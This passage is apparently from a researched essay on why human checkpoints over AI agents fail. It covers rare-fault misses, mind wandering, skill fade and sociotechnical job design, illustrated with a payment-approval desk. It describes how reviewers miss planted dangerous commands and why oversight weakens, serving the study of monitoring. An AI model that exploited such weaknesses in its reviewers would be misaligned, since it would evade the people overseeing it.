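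A reviewer who is as skilled as the daydreamer but reluctant to reject anything catches 36% of faults. Each catches about one and a half faults a day, so an employer who measured only detection rates could not tell them apart. But the daydreamer still holds about 4 sound payments a day, compared with 0.4 for the reluctant reviewer. *Beyond detection rate* makes the general case for recording such false alarms in vigilance research. At a checkpoint, false alarm counts help an employer decide whether to shorten the stretches of review or make it easier to hold a payment.

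### Faults that hardly ever appear

Rare faults are harder to catch even when people haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

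Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the service had missed.

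The two settings differed in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and read the cases in one sitting of about three hours. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients. That seems right, though a hospital reading room may also have interruptions that a laboratory doesn't.

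The false alarm rate does not fit neatly with the usual explanation that rarity makes people more reluctant to report what they see. If only reluctance had changed, then by the standard formula, false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10% as misses rose from 12% to 30%. They fell only to 20%, which was not a statistically significant change. The mismatch could be due to chance, since there were just 50 healthy cases, but the radiologists may also have searched less well in the clinic.

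### Rushing and mind wandering

Some missed targets in laboratory searches occur because people see the target but press "absent" out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 people to find tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people without this key missed 31% of the tools. People with the key initially missed 27%, but their corrections reduced this to 10%.

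Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this would matter much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image, compared with under three seconds in their experiment. Evans and colleagues later found a large effect among radiologists, so hasty responses can't be the whole explanation. The payment reviewer spends 63 seconds on each payment, which is similar to a radiologist's pace. A developer answering a stream of permission prompts works more like the people looking for tools, and might benefit from a few seconds to withdraw an approval before the agent acts on it.

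*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to stop people from missing targets more often when targets are rare. These included making people wait before they answered and showing them live which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. Video recording made people find more targets overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity. Planting extra targets did help, apparently because people then expected targets more often.

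Boredom may be a large part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most analyses, the rarity of the targets added little to predicting misses once the researchers took mind wandering into account.

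Dewis and colleagues still conclude, sensibly, that rarity has some direct effect. With 27 people in one condition and 33 in the other, their experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The link between rarity and mind wandering is also inconsistent. People searching for rare targets reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a target, but not clearly more on those without one, even though boredom should affect both.

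Daydreaming, unlike rushing, can make people slower. People searching for rare targets generally answer "absent" faster, but Dewis and colleagues found that mind wandering slowed those answers. An employer who treats a long time spent on each payment as proof of careful review could therefore be rewarding daydreaming.

Some kinds of fault are much rarer than the average base rate suggests, and reviewers may be especially likely to miss them. In mammography, about 0.5% of cases have cancer, but one sign of possible cancer appears in fewer than 0.05%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. At the payment desk, duplicates might make up most of the four daily faults, while a fraudster's account number appears once a month. A reviewer could have a good overall detection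 rate and still miss nearly all the fraud.

Several of these mechanisms could explain the results of Anthropic's experiment. The testers had coding work to do, which favours complacency, and each saw only one planted command, so the target was extremely rare. They also answered many similar prompts in a row. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to vary them independently, for example by planting one dangerous command for some testers and ten for others while keeping the coding task the same.

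### Whether checking less is a mistake

It is usually sensible to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one, and hardly anyone verifies a pocket calculator's sums. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued in the early 2000s that missed failures therefore don't prove complacency. Someone watching several displays can't look at all of them at once, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would check and then show that people check less.

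For a payment, the ideal is fairly easy to calculate. Let c be the cost of reviewing one payment and L the loss if a faulty one goes out. With base rate p and detection rate d, a review is worthwhile when

p · d · L > c

Suppose the reviewer costs the company $40 an hour, so a 63-second review costs $0.70, and a proper review catches 75% of faults. If 1% of payments are faulty, and ignoring the cost of false alarms, review pays for itself when the possible loss from a faulty payment exceeds 0.70 / (0.01 · 0.75), or about $93. If the agent improves until only 0.1% of payments are faulty, the threshold rises to about $933.

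A reviewer who approves $50 payments without checking them is therefore making good use of the company's time. Skipping the check on $20,000 payments loses money, because at the 1% base rate each review would save an expected $150 and costs 70 cents of work. Two reviewers who each skipped one of these groups would have the same checking rate if they skipped the same number of payments, so the rate alone can't show whether either is complacent.

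Deciding how much evidence should be enough to hold a payment is a separate problem, and signal detection theory has a standard answer to it. The ideal reviewer holds a payment when

(likelihood of the evidence if faulty) / (likelihood of the evidence if sound) > [(1 − p) / p] · (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With a base rate of 1%, the first factor on the right is 99. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the reviewer should demand very strong evidence before flagging a problem. Evans and colleagues make this point about everyday life, where someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is usually right to doubt it.

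But the costs at a checkpoint are seldom equal. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to sort out, it costs about $6.70 of the reviewer's time. When a miss costs 99 times that, or roughly $660, the higher cost offsets the rarity of faults, so rarity no longer justifies reluctance to hold a payment. For larger payments, the ideal reviewer should hold a payment even when the evidence slightly suggests it is sound. Evans and colleagues consider the low-prevalence effect adaptive in most circumstances but perhaps not in medical screening, where a miss can be far worse than a false alarm.

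People don't seem able to adjust to such stakes at will. Fleck and Mitroff warned participants that targets would be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically, but those who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of targets. One of the researchers behind the mammogram experiment writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this. Laboratory participants lose nothing by missing a picture of a hammer, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people with something at stake. The radiologists' behaviour is better evidence because they believed they were reading real patients' mammograms.

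The simulator experiment doesn't fit a purely rational account very well either. A rational monitor would pay more attention to a routine that was always poor than to one that was always good, but Parasuraman and colleagues attribute complacency to constant reliability, whether high or low. Moray's objection still has some force, though, because their detection rates don't show how often an ideal participant would have looked.

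A reviewer who tries to follow the ideal rule needs to know the base rate of faults, but they see only the faults they catch. The reluctant reviewer catches 1.4 faults in 400 payments and could reasonably conclude that about 0.36% are faulty, when the true figure is 1%. They would then stop reviewing payments with a possible loss below about $259, instead of the $93 threshold that the true rate implies. As a result, they would catch fewer faults, reasonably lower their estimate again and review even less.

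The amount of checking that is best for the company may not be best for the reviewer. The $20,000 loss falls on the company, while the reviewer bears the tedium of each check and the annoyance of colleagues whose payments are late. Calling the reviewer careless does little to change these incentives. And if most payments aren't worth reviewing, the company has no good reason to ask a person to approve each one.

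## How reviewers lose, or never gain, the skill to judge the work

A payment reviewer can be rested, attentive and eager to catch fraud, and still approve a transfer to a fraudster because they don't know what a suspicious change of bank details looks like. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to put people in this position. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but Mitchell and colleagues think her argument also applies to AI agents, and that long use of agents wears down the abilities oversight needs.

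### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of duties, including those too hard to program. When the process behaves abnormally, the operator is supposed to work out why and take over.

Taking over from automation requires skills the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge points out that a formerly experienced operator who has been watching the automation may now be an inexperienced one. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

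Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people find it easier to recall what they use often. Bainbridge also argues that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by applying it and finding out whether they were right, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

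Someone who only monitors an automated process and calls for help still has to know what correct behaviour looks like. Companies also usually install automation because it makes better decisions than the operator, so the operator can't check the decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most investment in training that person.

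Suppose the company with the payment desk lets its agent send 380 of the 400 daily payments unreviewed and escalate the 20 it can't resolve. The reviewer now has about 20 minutes for each payment instead of 63 seconds. But all 20 are hard, and the reviewer no longer sees the ordinary invoices from which a clerk learns what each supplier normally charges.

Some of Bainbridge's argument depends on the time pressure that operators such as pilots face. A payment reviewer is under less pressure and can hold a payment to ask a colleague. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically when that is simple and cheap, and she considers people impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Her point about monitoring applies better to payment review, since a reviewer who doesn't recognise a fault has no reason to hold the payment.

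### Lost skill, missing skill and missing context

A clerk who matched invoices by hand for ten years and has since only approved payments may suffer skill fade, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A clerk who joined after the agent arrived may never have learned to match invoices at all. Medical writers call these problems deskilling and never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the two alongside "mis-skilling", which means learning the AI's errors as correct practice. For example, a new clerk might wrongly learn from the agent's mistakes that consultancy invoices never need an order number.

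A fully skilled clerk can also lack knowledge of the particular case. Bainbridge observed that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A clerk who opens a payment without its history doesn't know that somebody phoned yesterday to change the supplier's bank details, and a developer who returns to an agent after a 45-minute run is in much the same position. Both need the history of the case and time to read it, which a refresher course wouldn't give them.

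False alarms can help an employer recognise skill fade as well as daydreaming and reluctance. Suppose skill fade lowers a payment reviewer's sensitivity from 2.7 to 1.7, but they still wrongly hold 2% of sound payments. By the standard formula,

z(d) = 1.7 + z(0.02) = 1.7 − 2.05 = −0.35

which gives a detection rate of about 36%, or 1.4 faults a day instead of 3. The daydreaming and reluctant reviewers catch about as many, but the reviewer with faded skills still holds about 8 sound payments a day, far more than either of them. More training in fraud is a sensible remedy here.

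### How fast unused skills fade

Until recently, the latest peer-reviewed journal article pooling results from many studies of skill fade was a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, notes that earlier researchers generally found greater losses after longer gaps in practice, but mostly studied gaps of days or weeks. People at work may go months or years without using a skill.

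The journal version of Tatel's analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in about 6.5 months if researchers measured accuracy, and in about 13 months if they measured speed. After a long break, a former expert might therefore still work quickly but make more mistakes.

The 6.5-month figure comes from an analysis of skills with a physical component, and judging an invoice has almost none, so it should not be used to estimate how long a payment reviewer's skill lasts. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* covers workplace training more broadly, with 111 results. It found a moderate loss overall (effect size −0.38) but no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. Reviewers also still see the work every day, which might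 slow the loss compared with stopping completely.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a case much closer to the payment desk. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than a decade. When the accountants lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This looks like a real loss of skill and not just reduced effort, although we don't know whether they could still have spotted an error in the system's output.

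### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Some skills survive disuse much better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that tells the pilot how to steer.)

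The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. While descending towards the airport with both aids off, they strayed from the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases and from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, which none of them practised. Seven of the 16 misjudged where to abandon the landing, usually by miles, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

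The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail, which comes closer to testing oversight. The pilots evidently found it easier to notice a problem than to respond to it. In 47 of 48 failures, the pilot said that something was wrong. But five pilots did not visibly compare the faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five drifted off their altitude. Six did not cross-check the faulty heading indicator.

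Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, with no earlier baseline or comparison group, so their results can't show that any pilot had become worse. Forgetting is still a likely explanation, since all 16 pilots reported considerable early training in the older navigation method. Casner and colleagues also summarise a 1971 experiment that did measure change, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills held up well, but cognitive skills such as recalling procedures had deteriorated significantly.

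Inattention may also contribute to the loss of skill. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and so lost the practice it gave them. But they may simply have daydreamed more during the test. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in refresher training did no better when instruments failed, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

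These results are discouraging for people who oversee agents, because reviewing a plan or a payment depends almost entirely on cognitive skills.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most widely discussed evidence about AI and skill fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible adenomas (growths that may become cancerous) on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some in the three months before AI was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after.

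Three months seems a short time for doctors who had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, and were still performing them, to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that continuous exposure to AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost ability.

A change in patients could also lower the rate. In Norwegian data from another study, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, and in 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15 in every 100 patients came from the second group instead of the first, the overall rate would fall by 6 percentage points without any change in the doctors. A shift that large isn't an obvious explanation for the whole Polish result, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out smaller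 ones. Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing.

The Norwegian data come from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

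| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish drop corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below this range. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths, but it suggests that a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, though a smaller one is still possible. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so their results are harder to interpret. Their third phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some loss.

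Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If performance recovers after doctors stop using AI, the Polish doctors had probably relaxed or changed their habits, though they might also have lost some skill and relearned it quickly.

That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term abilities, but less so about checkpoints, because a person who oversees an agent every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors. Even for doctors in that position, the evidence is mixed. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found no decline in what they detected without it, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

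### Skills that never form

New reviewers may not have the skill to judge the work in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

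Shen and Tamkin chose the questions with oversight in mind, testing debugging (finding out why code fails), reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code. The gap between the groups was largest for debugging and smallest for reading. This makes sense, because both groups had read code during the tasks, but the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and the typical programmer with AI only one. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it is less certain than the overall result.

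Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who understood less may have relied on the AI more.

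The experiment shows a failure to learn, not skill fade. It can't show how long the gap would last, because the quiz came straight after the tasks. The programmers also had little reason to study Trio, since they received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible. Some in the AI group later said they had felt lazy or wished they had paid more attention. At work, people have more reason to learn a tool they will use again, although deadlines can discourage them from learning it.

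Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at effort in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their second experiment, 585 people practised fractions with or without an AI assistant and then solved three problems on their own. Those who had used AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

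Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the AI group must have missed useful practice, tried less hard or both. Of the problems they didn't skip, the AI group solved about 79% and the others about 83%, so giving up seems to explain only part of the gap. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its method of excluding weak participants worked less well in the AI group and may have exaggerated the difference.

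Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised their scores by 0.27 standard deviations when they later worked without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. In the fractions experiment, people who asked for hints also did better than those who asked for answers.

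An agent that finishes a task and asks for approval resembles the assistant that supplies answers. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did because agents require even less participation from the user. This seems likely, but they did not test it.

### Whether reviewers need to be able to do the work

This may not matter much, because reviewing and doing are different skills. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, calls verification "a different, generally easier cognitive task" than production. For example, a developer who could not write an optimal sorting algorithm can verify that one works.

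Sorting is much easier to check than to do. A good method needs roughly 10,000 comparisons to put 1,000 numbers in order, but checking that the list is in order takes only 999. The reviewer must also check that the list contains the same numbers as before, because a program that returned a thousand zeros would pass the first check. Someone who knew little about how sorting programs go wrong might not think to do this.

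Some checks at the payment desk, such as comparing an account number with the supplier file, need hardly any experience. Judging whether a supplier would plausibly have moved its account to another country takes much more. Omissions are especially difficult to catch because everything on the screen may be correct. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, imagines a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, and asks when the lawyer would lose the feel for a strategic omission. To notice a missing clause, the lawyer needs an idea of what the contract should contain, which is a large part of knowing how to draft it.

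Research on skill fade gives little direct evidence either way, because most studies tested whether people could do the work.

| Study | What people did in the test | Did it test reviewing? |
|---|---|---|
| *Procedural skill retention and decay* | Performed physical skills they had learned | No |
| Casner and colleagues | Flew, navigated and dealt with failed instruments | Partly |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Searched for adenomas without AI | No |
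| Pedersen and colleagues | Searched for polyps without AI | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | Answered questions about debugging, code and concepts | Partly |
| Liu and colleagues | Solved fraction problems | No |

The doctors were looking for growths themselves, not checking what an AI had marked or missed. Shen and Tamkin tested skills that reviewers need, but did not ask anyone to approve or reject an agent's work.

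In the two partial tests, people did better at the easier parts of reviewing. Pilots noticed that something was wrong but often failed to investigate, and the programmers with AI fell furthest behind in working out why code fails. A reviewer with the same weakness would notice that a payment was odd but be unable to tell whether it was faulty, and so would have to hold many sound payments or let more faulty ones through.

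Tatel points out that a person who can recognise a correct performance can't necessarily produce it. Employers need to know whether someone who can no longer do a task can still judge it. Football referees suggest this is possible, since they judge players who are far better at football than they are. But referees train specifically to referee, and they spend years making decisions that others review.

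*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which discusses university mathematics, sensibly argues that students don't necessarily have to learn to check proofs by writing them unaided, but they do have to acquire the underlying knowledge somehow. A student who can state a definition but can't use it may struggle to check an AI's proof that relies on it. *From authoring to editing* treats reviewing AI-written medical notes as a clinical skill that schools can teach and assess. One of its goals is for trainees to find and correct invented facts and omissions.

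People probably can't learn to review by reviewing unless they find out when they were wrong. Bainbridge thought that knowledge develops only through use and feedback. The payment reviewer never hears about the faults that got through, so they could approve 100,000 payments a year and learn very little about fraud. The developer who approved code in an unfamiliar language because the lines "looked legit" would also have learned little from that review, unless the code later failed.

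Some clients already treat reviewing as work that needs little skill, though correcting fluent but wrong text takes skill and time. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), which draws on interviews with freelancers, reports that clients hire them to correct AI output and pay less than they once paid for original work. Freelancers build their skills mainly through paid jobs, so they lose practice as well as income.

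When a task exceeds the reviewer's competence, *HAIF* recommends escalating it or training the reviewer. If nobody can verify the result, it recommends against delegating the task to AI at that level of autonomy. Where AI is more capable than every available person, it recommends automated tests and formal verification instead of "performative human review". But someone has to notice that the task exceeds the reviewer's competence. *Ascertaining Learning* warns that people who can't judge their own understanding also can't tell when they need to check, so an employer can't rely on reviewers to report that their skills have declined.

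## Designing the work and the technology together

The payment reviewer is bored, gets no feedback and knows little about the suppliers. All three problems arose because the company automated the steps an agent could do and gave a person whatever was left. Researchers who study sociotechnical systems have objected to designing work this way since about 1950, starting with their research in British coal mines.

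### The origin in the coal mines

Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that in 1949 productivity in the newly nationalised mines had not kept up with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, who was training as a researcher at the Tavistock Institute, revisited the South Yorkshire colliery where he had been a miner. In a new seam he found groups of men who swapped tasks and shifts among themselves and needed very little supervision. They produced a lot of coal, had few accidents and were seldom absent.

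The miners told Trist and Bamforth that they had adapted a practice from before mechanisation, when a small group took responsibility for the whole job of getting coal. With mechanisation came "longwall" mining, in which many men worked a long face of coal. Managers had given each man a single task and left supervisors to coordinate them.

Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper started sociotechnical research, but it described only the troubles of conventional longwall mining. The regional coal board stopped the study of the new seam and did not want the paper to mention it. Trist thinks the board feared losing control to the groups. Good evidence about the alternative came later, from the Durham coalfield.

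### One team and fourteen groups

In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Both used the same cutting technology and a three-shift cycle. Men undercut the coal and blasted it, and fillers then shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof. On the next shift, pullers moved the conveyor and the steel supports forward for the next cut. Careless work at one stage made the next stage harder.

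On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay. Cutters were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and set their props without much thought for the pullers. The pullers left old props lying where the cutters had to work.

These men spent 32% of their time on work outside the main cycle. Trist and colleagues judged that 7 percentage points of this were unavoidable and that the other 25 were work one group had made for another. Nobody objected, because the pit paid for the extra work.

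On the other face, 41 men formed a single team. They shared their pay equally and decided among themselves who did what. The average man worked at 3.6 main tasks instead of one.

| | Fourteen groups | One team |
|---|---|---|
| Output per manshift (one man working one shift) | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
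| Shifts missed with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |

Part of the difference in tonnage came from the single team's thicker layer of coal and more reliable haulage. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced in its own conditions: 4.5 tons for the fourteen groups and 5.6 for the single team. Adjusting for these estimates reduces the single team's lead from about 51% to about 22%. The adjustment may favor the fourteen groups too much, because their haulage was poor partly as a result of managers repeatedly taking maintenance workers away to help with late cycles. Without the allowance for haulage, the fourteen groups reached only 67% of their potential.

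The main weakness, which Trist and colleagues acknowledge, is that they compared only one coal face of each kind. They expected some conventional faces to outproduce some self-organising ones, and thought their result established the direction of the difference but perhaps not its size.

The managers had not noticed that anything was wrong. They had recommended the conventional face to the researchers as "very normal", and when they saw the results they did not at first believe that the way the team was organised could be the cause. A company whose reviewers have always missed most faults could easily make the same mistake, because it has never seen reviewers do better.

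### Two teams with the same pay

Trist and colleagues then compared the single team with its neighbour in the same pit. The neighbouring team also organised itself and shared its pay, under the same agreement and with the same equipment. But its men mostly kept to one task and one place, while those in the first team rotated between tasks and moved between work groups more than twice as often.

The rotating team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal throughout. The teams differed more when the seam deteriorated and the men had to shift heavier loads in shorter shifts. One-day absences then doubled in the team with fixed jobs but hardly changed in the rotating team.

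Trist and colleagues attributed this to how the teams handled delays. Men with fixed jobs tried to clear any backlog before their shift ended, to avoid passing it on to their workmates. Men who rotated had worked all the shifts and knew how much each could absorb, so they spread a backlog over two or three.

The rotating team also moved men around less as conditions got worse. It kept its most experienced men in the crucial jobs and never sent substitutes to places where the roof was bad. This suggests that reviewers should learn several jobs in ordinary times and leave the hardest cases to whoever handles them best. Rotation gave the men more varied work, which is studied separately as job enrichment, but it also taught them how their jobs fitted together.

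### Joint optimization

The Tavistock researchers first wrote about finding the best match between people and technology. Fred Emery, one of Trist's collaborators, reformulated this as joint optimization. He argued that optimizing only the technical side or only the social side produces a worse result overall.

Let V(t, s) be how well the whole system performs with technology t and work organisation s. A company that fits people around finished technology picks t first and then looks for the best s to go with it. In joint optimisation, the company chooses t and s together to maximise V. The two methods can give different results when the best technology depends on how the company organises the work.

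Suppose the company with the payment desk can buy either an agent that fills in each transfer or one that lists discrepancies and leaves a person to fill in the transfer. It can also either keep its single approver or spread the work among staff who each know a few suppliers. The table gives invented figures for how many of the four daily faults each combination would catch.

| | Single approver | Staff who know the suppliers |
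|---|---|---|
| Agent fills in the transfer | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Agent lists discrepancies | 1.0 | 3.5 |

With a single approver, the agent that fills in transfers looks better, because one person has no time to complete 400 of them. If the company buys that agent and reorganises the staff afterwards, it catches 2 faults a day. It would have caught 3.5 if it had considered both decisions together. (The comparison ignores labour costs, which a real company could not.)

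### Three of Cherns's principles

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned this research into nine design principles in 1976. Mumford lists all nine in *Socio-technical design*, and three apply directly to checkpoints.

Designers should specify no more than is essential, which Cherns called minimal critical specification. This often means giving a group clear objectives and letting it decide how to meet them. A company might require staff to confirm a new account with the supplier before paying into it, but let them decide who phones the supplier and when.

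A second principle deals with variances, which are deviations from an expected standard. If designers can't eliminate a variance, people should control it as close as possible to where it arises. The group that experiences the problem should solve it rather than hand it to a supervisor.

Cherns also wanted information to go first to the people who need it to act. Mumford contrasts this with bureaucratic companies, which collect figures on a group's performance and send them to management. At the payment desk, a supplier's complaint about a wrong payment would go to the person who approved that payment as well as to the head of accounts.

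According to *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, a summary of the 1976 paper, Cherns defended these ideas on grounds of efficiency and reliability, and left open the details of how to put them into practice. One difficulty is that companies deliberately separate the person who enters a supplier's bank details from the person who releases the money, so that one dishonest employee can't do both. Controlling fraud near its source should therefore mean adding an early check and keeping an independent one later where the stakes justify it.

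### Tracing faults through a paper mill

A company that wants to control variances near their source has to find out where they come from. Engelstad (1969), in *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control*, describes how researchers did this at the Hunsfos pulp and paper mill in Norway. The project ran from 1964 to 1967 with the backing of the national employers' and union federations. Trist later set out the method in nine steps, which the mill illustrates well:

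1. Survey the whole department. The researchers interviewed employees at every level and studied old production records.
2. List the operations that change the material. The pulp department boiled wood chips in acid, screened out knots and dirt, and bleached some of the pulp.
3. Identify the key variances, meaning those that significantly affect output, quality or costs, and work out how they are connected. Sticky resin from fir clogged the screens, and the timber varied with how it had grown and how long it had been in storage. The researchers and the mill's own technologists recorded the connections in a matrix.
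4. Establish who controls each variance. For this, the researchers asked where in the process someone could notice it, report it or act on it.
5. Ask people how they see their own jobs. One boilerman had discovered that a particular boiler was especially good for a certain wood, and had kept this to himself.
6. Examine the supporting departments. When equipment broke down, the operators depended on a foreman to call in repairers from elsewhere.
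7. Examine the suppliers and users of the department's work. If the pulp workers didn't deal with some of the variation in the timber, the papermakers could only downgrade the paper.
8. Consider management's policies and plans. Managers wanted better quality, but the production bonus depended on the number of batches.
9. Propose changes, going back to earlier steps where necessary.

The fourth step revealed a fault that was easy to fix. About an hour after the screening of a new batch began, laboratory workers prepared test sheets that showed how clean the pulp was. The worker at the screens knew how to read these sheets and could have used them to correct the batch while it was still running. But the laboratory sent them to the foreman, who was often away from the office, and to supervisors in other departments, so the screen worker got the information too late.

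The mill then trained operators in one another's jobs, gave the group its own repairer and installed telephones in each section. It set up a place on the shop floor where everyone could see the latest measurements. In January 1966 it introduced a group bonus for quality.

Engelstad used the size of this bonus as a measure of quality. The bonus averaged 45% more per week in the second half-year than in the first, and then settled at 24% more. Contacts between operators rose from 26 to 44 per shift. In meetings during 1966, operators suggested 53 improvements, compared with about one a year through the company's suggestion scheme.

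Some of the rise in quality probably had nothing to do with the redesign. The timber was abnormal early in 1966 and returned to normal before the summer, so the first half-year is a low starting point. The researchers also had no comparison department. At the conference where Engelstad presented the study, someone asked whether the operators had improved because they were getting special attention. Engelstad replied that the team had done nothing to avoid this and considered it a good thing. That is a reasonable attitude for a manager, but it is unclear how long the improvement would last without the researchers.

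### A variance table for the payment desk

The same questions apply to the payment process. The table traces four plausible faults from where each arises to the approval screen.

| Fault | Where it arises | Who could see it first | What the final approver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's account number | An email asks the company to change a supplier's bank details | The clerk who updates the supplier file, by phoning the supplier on a known number | An account number that matches the file |
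| Duplicate invoice | The supplier sends the same bill by post and by email | Software that searches earlier invoices as each new one arrives | An ordinary invoice |
| Goods that never arrived | The delivery | The warehouse worker who was expecting them | An invoice that matches the order |
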